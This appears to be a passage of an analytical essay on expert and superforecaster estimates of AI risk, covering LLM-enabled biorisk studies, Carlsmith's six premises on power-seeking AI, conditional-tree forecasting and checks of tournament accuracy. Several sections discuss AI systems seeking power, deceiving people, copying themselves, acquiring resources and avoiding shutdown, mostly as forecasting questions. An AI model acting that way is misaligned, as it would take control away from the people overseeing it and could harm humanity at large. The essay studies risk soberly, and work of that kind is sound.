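The Delphi experts covered every kind of AI risk and harm. In July 2025, about two months before their first round, FRI published a far narrower study of how much large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, would raise the risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That threshold is 2,000 times LEAP's lower one of 50 deaths, but the tournament's definition of a catastrophe requires about 8,000 times as many deaths as the epidemic study's threshold.

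The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts specialised in biology or biosecurity rather than AI, and 59% of them had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. FRI found them at leading molecular biology labs, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. They were well placed to judge how hard it is to cause an epidemic, but less so to judge how quickly AI would improve.

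### A single year, with or without AI

Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic of this size in 2028 alone, so their answers look much smaller than the tournament's forecasts for such an epidemic by 2100, which cover more than 75 years.

*AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post about the full study, says that $1 trillion in damage would also have counted. An epidemic could do that much damage through lockdowns while killing fewer than 100,000 people. Still, 100,000 deaths and $1 trillion in damage are much closer in severity than LEAP's 50 deaths and $100 billion.

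The forecasts cover epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, including those in which AI plays no part, such as one caused by a virus escaping from a laboratory. FRI measured AI's contribution by how much participants' forecasts rose when they assumed that LLMs had some new ability. It gave them 13 such assumptions, including a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments.

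The table gives the median expert's answers for 2028, with the multiples and ten-year figures that follow from them:

| What the experts assumed | Chance in 2028 | Multiple of baseline | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 | 3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the test | 1.5% | 5 | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% | 4.2 | 12% |
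| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 | 4% |

The chance of at least one epidemic in ten years is one minus the chance of having none. At 0.3% a year, the chance of none is 0.997 to the tenth power, or about 97%, which leaves a 3% chance of at least one. At 1.5% a year, the same calculation gives 14%. Multiplying 1.5% by ten would give 15%, which is slightly too high because it counts a decade with two epidemics twice.

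The calculation assumes that the risk is known, constant and independent from year to year, but forecasters may not share that assumption. A forecaster might think there's a 10% chance that AI has made epidemics very easy to cause, with a 15% risk every year, and a 90% chance that it has made no difference and the risk is practically zero. Their forecast for 2028 would be 1.5%, but their ten-year forecast would be only about 8%, because they think the risk will probably stay near zero for the whole decade. FRI asked only about 2028, so the 14% is an extrapolation from the experts' answer.

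The order of the second and third scenarios is surprising. An AI that enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus sounds far more dangerous than one that does well on a written test, but the median forecast for the flu scenario was a quarter of a percentage point lower. With only 46 experts, that difference may mean nothing. It's also possible that many of them gave a similar answer to any scenario that gave them a general sense that AI had become dangerous at biology.

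### How much safeguards would help

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Major economies would also require firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures lowered the forecast risk by 0.85 percentage points, almost nine tenths of the 0.95 points that AI had added.

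In the flu scenario, safeguards cut the forecast risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The other headline figure, 1.5%, is for the written test, so it isn't the starting point for that reduction.

The 0.4% also assumes that companies and governments adopt the measures. A forecaster who accepts both figures but sees only an even chance of adoption should put the risk in the flu scenario at about 0.8%. The condition about private weights may be especially hard to meet, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. *AI and Biological Risk* judged in 2025 that openly available models could probably already give experts some dangerous help.

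### The test result that came early

Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio compared AI with teams of virologists on the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top-performing team by April 2025. *AI and Biological Risk* gives o3's score as 43.8%, against an average of 22.1% for individual virologists answering questions in their own specialities. FRI thought LLMs had probably reached a second of the 13 capabilities.

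Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply a risk of 1.5% for 2028, not 0.3%. But the experts gave the 1.5% figure while picturing a system that most of them thought was at least five years away. If a test turns out to be much easier for AI than they expected, passing it may also be weaker evidence of what AI can help people do.

FRI's next survey, conducted after o3 had passed the test, gives some support to that more cautious reading. If the new respondents had agreed with the earlier experts about what the test meant, their starting forecast for 2028 should have been near 1.5%, five times the earlier baseline of 0.3%. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was still 0.3%. However, the new group had a different make-up (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists), and some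 of them may have expected safeguards to work.

### What a laboratory trial changed

The second survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use LLMs from the summer of 2025. Before the results came out, the median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

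Those percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial provides little evidence that LLMs made novices worse. It also doesn't rule out that LLMs helped them by a useful amount. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the report on the trial, estimates that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Novices with LLMs also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

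Results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with little training in biology could perform at or above expert level with an LLM's help. The results probably differ because laboratory work takes practical skills that novices can't easily learn from text, and that a written test like the one o3 passed measures only indirectly.

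FRI's 2025 panel underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test, which suggests that forecasts of the risk were too low. Its later panel overestimated how much AI would help novices at a laboratory bench, which suggests they were too high.

When 65 of the respondents forecast again after learning the results, 26 lowered their probability of an epidemic in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems a reasonable response to a small trial of models that would be about three years old by 2028.

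Parry and colleagues also asked how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change the forecasts. If 25% of the novices with LLMs succeeded, against 5% of those without, the median forecast for 2028 would be 0.7%, a little over twice the usual 0.3%. One likely reason the risk would rise less than the fivefold difference in success rates is that the event includes accidents and attacks by trained scientists, neither of which depends on novices' skill.

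Respondents didn't expect a result like that soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with LLMs was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. Forecasters badly underestimated AI on the written test, so these numbers could easily be too low.

Surveys like these go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to address this with its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard on which several AI models forecast biological and other catastrophic risks every week. It may be useful for spotting changes, but it is less useful as a second opinion because the models search the web before they answer and can find FRI's own surveys there.

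### Whether experts and superforecasters agree

FRI's chief executive has described superforecasters and experts as "relatively aligned" so far on the risks AI poses in biology and cybersecurity. That would be a big change from the tournament's roughly eightfold gap on extinction from AI. FRI's summary of the 2025 study calls the two groups' results "similar" without giving the superforecasters' numbers, but *AI and Biological Risk* quotes some of them:

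| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters | Higher group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.38% | Superforecasters, by a factor of 1.3 |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% | 0.7% | Experts, by a factor of 2.1 |
| AI gives novices several kinds of practical help | 2.3% | 3% | Superforecasters, by a factor of 1.3 |

The chief executive is right about the level of risk. The largest difference is about twofold, and the superforecasters are more worried in two of the three rows. With only 22 superforecasters, even the twofold difference could be partly due to chance.

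The groups agreed less about what the test result would mean for the risk. The result multiplied the experts' forecast by five and the superforecasters' by less than two, while practical help for novices multiplied both by nearly eight. The superforecasters apparently saw a much bigger difference than the experts did between answering questions about laboratory work and enabling people to do it. The laboratory trial has so far supported that view, although it does not directly measure how likely an epidemic is.

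Individuals can also disagree widely even when group medians are similar. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. That is at least a 200-fold difference, far larger than the gap between the typical expert and the typical superforecaster. The range narrowed after respondents saw the trial results and each other's forecasts.

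Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities than biorisk experts for both catastrophe and extinction from pathogens. The exception was a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen, where the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for experts. Both groups could start from a long historical record, as they could with asteroids. The 2025 question had a shorter record, but its near deadline and modest threshold left less room for disagreement about how the world might change.

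### What one pathway can and can't tell us

FRI's biology question describes a specific scenario in which LLMs make more people capable of causing an epidemic and some of them do so, on purpose or by accident. Forecasters asked about "AI catastrophe" must each imagine how the deaths come about. Because FRI's question specifies a mechanism, researchers can test part of it within months, as Active Site did. A laboratory trial would have given the experts much less reason to change their answers if they had forecast only extinction by 2100.

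Past laboratory accidents and biological attacks also provide a partial base rate, or record of how often similar events have happened. Its value for forecasting depends heavily on the disputed origin of COVID-19. If the virus came from a laboratory, humans have caused one epidemic far above the threshold in the past 75 years, which suggests an annual risk of about 1.3%, over four times the experts' baseline. If it didn't, the record is compatible with the experts' 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years.

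*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers a still narrower pathway, in which a lone attacker or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. Righetti puts the annual risk at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI gives substantial help and nobody adds safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave 0.1% and 0.6% for the same two scenarios. Both sets of estimates imply a six- or sevenfold increase, close to the multipliers in FRI's study. The uncertainty is large even for this well-defined pathway, with Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure running from 0.15% to 13%.

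Righetti's central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, though the toll could be higher if AI also helped discover new viruses. Ten million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in modern history, but only about 1% of the tournament's minimum for a catastrophe. A forecast for 100,000 deaths therefore can't be used as a forecast for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, even when the cause is the same.

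These studies also don't estimate the total risk of catastrophe from AI. Righetti says that other biological threats, such as attacks by states, need separate analysis, and FRI's question leaves out infrastructure failures, AI-assisted wars and everything else that panelists worried about in LEAP. FRI's capability scenarios concern LLMs, not the specialised AI tools that biologists use. They also assume that people cause the epidemic and AI only helps, so experts could give the same answers whether or not they fear that an AI system will pursue its own goals.

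## Estimates built from steps and conditions

FRI's biology studies examined how a new AI ability would change the probability of one route to disaster. Other researchers have broken the general risk of AI catastrophe into parts. Some multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, and others ask how much a smaller event along the way would change the final estimate. Unlike a single probability of extinction, both methods can help show where forecasters disagree. For example, two forecasters whose final estimates differ by a factor of ten may agree on the probability of every step but one.

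### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split one kind of AI risk into six premises in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report concerns advanced AI systems that make plans and understand, roughly, what they could gain from having power. The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the premises hold by 2070.

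Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probabilities of its premises. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Each running total in the table is the product of the probabilities up to that point.

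| Premise | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
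| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's first four probabilities (65% × 80% × 40% × 65%) gives about a 14% chance that by 2070 AI systems will have sought power in ways nobody intended and done more than $1 trillion in damage. Including the last two premises lowers the figure to about 5%, Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe.

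Hadshar lists the 14% beside the tournament's forecasts of AI catastrophe, but it is for a very different event. Its threshold of a trillion dollars is less than 1% of the world's annual output. The damage can build up over many incidents, and nobody has to die. In size, the event is much closer to LEAP's $100 billion threshold than to the death of a tenth of humanity. It also covers fewer causes than LEAP's question, leaving out criminals who use AI to steal money and systems that simply break down.

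### Where the superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would be able to build these systems, would want to use them and would find it hard to make them safe. They put the combined probability of these three conditions at 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave such systems only a 25% chance of doing a trillion dollars' worth of damage, so their total was 10%, close to Carlsmith's 14%.

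Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about what would follow damage on that scale. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AI systems would go on to disempower nearly everyone permanently, while the superforecasters gave 5%. Combining the superforecasters' first four answers with Carlsmith's last two gives 4%, close to Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5%. So almost all of the difference comes from their views on whether people could contain an AI disaster that had already become very expensive, and how bad it would be if they couldn't.

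Carlsmith regards that last judgement, the sixth premise, as largely a matter of philosophy. Two people who expected the same events could disagree about whether comfortable lives under the permanent rule of machines would destroy humanity's potential. Skill at forecasting elections doesn't help much with this question. The fifth premise is a more ordinary forecast, and the estimates for it differ most.

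Carlsmith's estimates imply a 38% chance that a trillion dollars in damage would escalate to existential catastrophe. For the superforecasters, multiplying 5% by 40% gives 2%. That figure is shaky because their overall estimate for all six premises was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians. Products of medians can mislead for the same reason as ratios of medians. Dividing the overall 1% by the 10% for a trillion dollars in damage gives a 10% chance of escalation instead.

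The superforecasters also answered some questions outside the chain. They gave a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is more than twice their 1% estimate for 2070 but covers 130 more years. Carlsmith noticed a tension between the 40% for AGI and the 80% for the systems in the first premise. The definitions differ, so the answers don't contradict each other, but it's unclear whether that difference is enough to explain a 40-point gap.

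Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Carlsmith didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, was unsure how far to trust their numbers over such long periods, and had already allowed for many thoughtful people seeing less risk. These are fair reasons for not adopting the 1%, but they don't explain why anyone should prefer 40% to 5% for the step from damage to disempowerment, where neither side has a comparable event to go by.

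### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Some critics think that a long chain of premises produces low estimates whatever its subject. Forecasters tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and multiplying six cautious numbers gives a small one. Six premises at 95% each give 74%, while six at 80% give 26%. People may also fail to fully assume, when they estimate each premise, that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars in damage despite everyone's efforts, safety is probably harder than we thought, and the next probability should be higher. Critics call these errors the multi-stage fallacy. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their multiplied answers differed from the ones they would have given directly. The fallacy could explain the fivefold gap between 0.2% and 1%, but so could the use of medians.

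*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that the report lists what must happen for a catastrophe, when it could have listed what must happen for humanity to reach a safe state. Suppose that safety requires six things, each 90% likely given the others. The chance of getting all six is 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of failure. Starting instead from six requirements for disaster, also at 90% each, gives a 53% chance of disaster. Neither list is wrong in itself, but each makes its outcome look harder to reach.

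### From interviews to forecasting questions

A chain of premises makes every forecaster consider the same route, whereas FRI's study of conditional trees let people choose their own. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, using the tournament's definition of extinction. They then named an event, usually by 2030, that was at least 10% likely to happen and would raise their estimate a lot if it did. The interviewers repeated the exercise for later dates, often 2050 and 2070, and promised $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions.

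FRI's staff turned these ideas into 75 questions, most of them with precise criteria. The experts weren't typical of their field. FRI found them through its funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%. That matters little for a study meant to produce good questions, but the questions mostly describe what people worried about AI think the early signs would be.

Two other groups, eight superforecasters and 11 experts concerned about AI, then made forecasts on some of the questions. The average estimate for extinction was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 17% among the experts. The superforecasters were supposed to spend about 20 minutes on each question. The experts had less time and saw only a few questions each, so at most six of them answered any one question.

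### How much an answer would change a forecast

FRI ranked the questions by their value of information, which measures how far someone expects the answer to move their estimate of extinction. Let *p* be a forecaster's current estimate. Suppose it would become *q₁* if the event happened and *q₀* if it didn't. Then:

Value of information = P(event) × D(*q₁*, *p*) + P(no event) × D(*q₀*, *p*)

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

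D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the estimate wouldn't change. To make scores comparable, FRI divides the result by its maximum possible value, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance and some other event a 20% chance. If the event happened, they would raise their extinction estimate to 30%. If it didn't, they would have to lower the estimate to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The two divergences are 0.154 and 0.017, and weighting them by 20% and 80% gives 0.044. The maximum is 0.325, so learning whether the event happened would remove, on average, about 14% of the forecaster's uncertainty.

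A more frightening event might raise the same forecaster's estimate to 50% but have only a 1% chance of happening. Its score would be 1.6%, because the event probably won't occur and the forecaster would learn almost nothing if it didn't. A high score therefore requires an event that is both plausible and important.

These conditional forecasts aren't estimates of what an event would cause. A forecaster might become more worried if governments passed strict AI laws, because something alarming must have happened to make them do it, even though the laws themselves could reduce the risk.

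### A million deaths and a failed response

The superforecasters' highest-scoring question was about a disaster that governments fail to learn from. Three things must happen by 2050:

- AI systems kill more than a million people in one incident, or in a series of related incidents within a year.
- A panel of experts judges that the people nominally in control of the AI, if there were any, didn't intend these deaths.
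- Within two years, a panel judges that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%.

The superforecasters put the chance of all this at 6%, so the chance of a million unintended deaths, with or without a good response, must be at least 6%. That is surprisingly high, given that they put the chance of extinction at a quarter of a percent. On average, they said such an event would multiply the risk of extinction by 23, and the question scored 6.3% of the maximum value of information. FRI didn't ask the experts this question.

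Superforecasters as a group can't consistently put the chance of extinction after the disaster at 5.75%, the result of multiplying their average extinction estimate of 0.25% by 23. If the disaster has a 6% chance, the probability of both the disaster and extinction would be 0.06 × 5.75%, or about 0.35%. That is more than the 0.25% they gave to extinction by any route.

The chance of extinction after the disaster can't be more than the overall chance of extinction divided by the chance of the disaster, which is 0.25% / 6%, or about 4.2%. This is about 17 times the overall chance. Whatever the starting estimate for extinction, the disaster can multiply it by at most one divided by the chance of the disaster.

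The survey checked each person's answers for this error, so the contradiction comes from averaging. McCaslin and colleagues attribute the question's high score to one of its seven respondents. If the other six wouldn't have changed their estimates, the seventh must have multiplied theirs by about 156 to produce an average of 23. To be consistent, that person must also have given the disaster less than a 0.7% chance. The 23 would then come mostly from someone who thought the disaster very unlikely, and the 6% from people who thought it fairly likely and would hardly change their estimates if it happened.

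The question had failed FRI's first screening, and the researchers added it back in a later survey. For superforecasters, the screening ranked questions by the median score, which one unusual person can barely affect, while the final ranking used the mean. The researchers defend the mean by arguing that one outlier among eight people may represent a real minority in a larger population. Using the mean is reasonable for finding questions worth asking more people, but it makes "23-fold" a poor description of superforecasters in general.

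A later survey gives a better idea of the group's view. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered four events together:

- the million deaths with a failed response
- AI cutting many people off from things like money or voting
- experts judging that pathogens able to cause extinction are feasible
- developers shutting down an AI system that had sought power

They gave each of the 16 possible combinations a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. If all four events happened, the risk of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before. No other combination raised it more, so in these answers the million deaths alone can't multiply the risk by more than 10.7. If none of the four happened, the risk would fall to about a third of what it was before.

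By then, two of the seven had also raised their estimates of extinction about fourfold, and the group's average had reached 0.94%. The researchers couldn't tell whether events in the meantime or the exercise itself had caused these changes.

A modest multiplier makes sense for this question. Many sceptics expect society to react well to early signs of danger. A million deaths would show that AI can kill on a huge scale without anyone intending it, and a failed response would remove a main reason to expect people to stop it next time. But because the question combines the deaths with the failed response, we can't tell how the superforecasters would react to a million deaths followed by effective laws, and they might even become less worried.

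### Losing access to money, votes or the internet

For both groups, the top question with a 2030 deadline was about a disaster that need not kill anyone: whether AI systems will shut a large number of people in one country out of some important part of life. Any one of several conditions would be enough, such as AI systems keeping 1% of the population from accessing much of their money for a year, stopping 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election, or cutting off more than a tenth of the population from all or part of the internet for three months.

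The table compares this with other possible warnings, using each group's average answers. The multiplier is the factor by which the event would increase the risk of extinction by 2100.

| Event | Superforecasters' probability | Multiplier | Experts' probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
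| An AI system from a top lab deceives people, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| Over a million unintended deaths and a failed response, by 2050 | 6% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |

The superforecasters' average multiplier of 13, like the 23, is too high, since an event with a 16% chance can't multiply a risk by more than about six. This time McCaslin and colleagues give the details, and most of the average comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a 100-fold increase. The other seven had an average multiplier of 1. Three of them wouldn't change their estimates, and one would lower theirs. The 13 therefore doesn't show that superforecasters in general would react to a smaller disaster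 far more strongly than the experts.

So the typical superforecaster wouldn't treat this disaster as evidence about the risk of extinction. That view is defensible because a government could meet the question's criteria by deliberately using AI to run a blacklist, without anyone losing control of the technology. The expert who suggested the idea had also imagined an inadequate response to the harm, but the final question doesn't require one.

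The outlier's view wasn't very stable either. Based on that person's answers, this question had 25% of the maximum value of information in the main survey, but 1.8% in a survey two months earlier that allowed about a minute per question.

The experts' reaction depended less on one person, though only five of them answered. Multiplying their average risk of 17% by 1.9 gives about 32%, an increase of 15 percentage points. They expected to change their minds much less after the other two warnings in the table. This is partly because someone who gives an event a 66% chance has already allowed for it in their estimate, and can't consistently multiply the risk by more than 1.5 when it happens. The deception warning was also easy to meet, because a top lab's own public report that its system had behaved deceptively would be enough.

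The experts would learn more from the state of safety research. Their highest-scoring question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no very capable AI system that safety researchers consider reliably on humanity's side. It scored nearly 15%, while a question about people losing access to money or votes scored 1.3%. Superforecasters tended to find visible harm more informative than technical results. With so few participants, no difference in score between individual questions was statistically significant, so the rankings are best read as suggestions for larger surveys.

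The study has firmer evidence for the interview method itself. According to the superforecasters, interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions with similar deadlines from forecasting websites. This was a fairly easy test, because those websites aren't trying to find questions with a high value of information.

### What the sceptics thought AI might do short of extinction

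The eight superforecasters had recently spent two months debating AI risk on the sceptical side of FRI's adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for all 22 participants. By the end of May 2023, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

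Both camps gave very similar lists of the best arguments on each side, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said it was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. These three were responding to the news in the months after the release of GPT-4 rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

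FRI also asked about outcomes that humanity would survive:

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| At least one of several severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The second row gives forecasts that AI will kill nearly five billion people. The sceptics thought this about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, so they expected most disasters of this size to leave enough people for humanity to recover. The concerned camp thought it only 1.6 times as likely. Both comparisons use group medians, and the two outcomes don't overlap perfectly, since a collapse could take longer than five years.

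The ratio between the two camps' forecasts was smaller for mass death than for existential catastrophe (32 versus 167), but the gap in percentage points was larger (31 versus 20). The sceptics also thought it very unlikely that AI would kill most people this century, so the disagreement wasn't just about whether a few survivors would hold out on remote islands.

The bottom row changes both the deadline and the harm, which now includes a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The study doesn't separate the two changes, but the longer period probably matters a great deal, because allowing for survivors while keeping the 2100 deadline still left a 32-fold difference. Some sceptics also said the longer period mattered. One thought the risk would look substantially different in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, after AI had time to become powerful and then turn against people.

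The two camps agreed more about whether powerful AI would arrive than about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. When FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants. Sceptics expected a long delay between AI becoming this capable and taking over that role, partly because AI would also need strong physical abilities and partly because some tasks would continue to require people.

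### Which events would bring the camps together

Participants suggested about 250 events that might change their minds, and FRI turned the best suggestions into questions with deadlines mostly in 2030. One question was about "escalating warning shots", two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. When participants had about an hour for the question, the median sceptic gave this a 0.25% chance and would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened. That large increase would still leave them far below the concerned camp.

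The concerned participants gave it a 5% chance, and their reaction is harder to interpret. In a ten-minute version of the question, their median estimate of existential catastrophe was 37% if the events happened and 23% if they didn't. In the hour-long version, it was 17% if they happened and still 23% if they didn't, so the same kind of disaster now lowered their estimate instead of raising it. The group had no more than 11 people, so a few changed answers may explain the reversal. But deadly incidents can be both evidence that AI is dangerous and a reason for governments to act, and the participants may have given more weight to government action when they had longer to think.

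A safety test was more promising than a disaster for bringing the camps together. FRI asked whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Concerned participants gave it 25%, and some would relax a little if years went by without such a result. Even so, FRI expected the answer to this question to narrow the gap between the camps by only about one percentage point, because sceptics thought a finding that would change their minds so much was very unlikely.

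Each camp would learn most from people like themselves. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. The concerned camp's was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe. If they did, the concerned camp's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Relying on trusted people could be sensible, since their changes of mind often mean that new evidence has appeared. But the two camps could also watch the same events until 2030 while waiting for different people to interpret them.

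Sceptics and concerned participants disagreed about which outcome needs a long chain of steps. Sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. A concerned participant replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival would require many things to go right. Critics have the same dispute with Carlsmith's premises.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned camp has to rely on long arguments because it predicts something unprecedented, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. Most past predictions of doom have been wrong, which supports that reply. But this record is less reassuring here, because the sceptics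 also expected, with 90% confidence, that machines will outperform people at nearly all valuable mental work this century, which is also unprecedented.

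## How far the forecasts can be trusted

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's questions had much earlier deadlines. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its check of the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers it knew by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. The 38 questions covered AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The results can show who foresaw the technology, but that is only part of judging its dangers.

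### Thirty-eight answers

FRI found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary from person to person). That is about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain it. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

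Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Accuracy on such questions is a poor guide to catastrophe forecasts. The no-change rule would also predict that AI will never kill a tenth of humanity, and it would appear correct in every year before such a catastrophe.

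FRI also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. A set of 38 questions could miss a weak relationship, especially when some cover topics far from AI risk, such as the price of hydrogen. Still, the result weakens the popular argument that the lower estimates deserve more trust because better forecasters make them. The participants who best predicted events were not less worried about AI, although those who best predicted other people's answers were.

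### What both groups missed about AI

The overall tie hides a large difference on AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
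| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, achieved in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But the results weren't independent, because all four depended on better language models. If they had overlapped completely, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters. So the experts gave the four results together a probability about 4 to 65 times as high as the superforecasters did.

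The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000.

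In all these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. It's an open question which case an AI catastrophe resembles more. There is more reason to trust the superforecasters' caution if a catastrophe is like other heavily promoted technologies that keep being delayed than if it will follow from the abilities that benchmarks measure.

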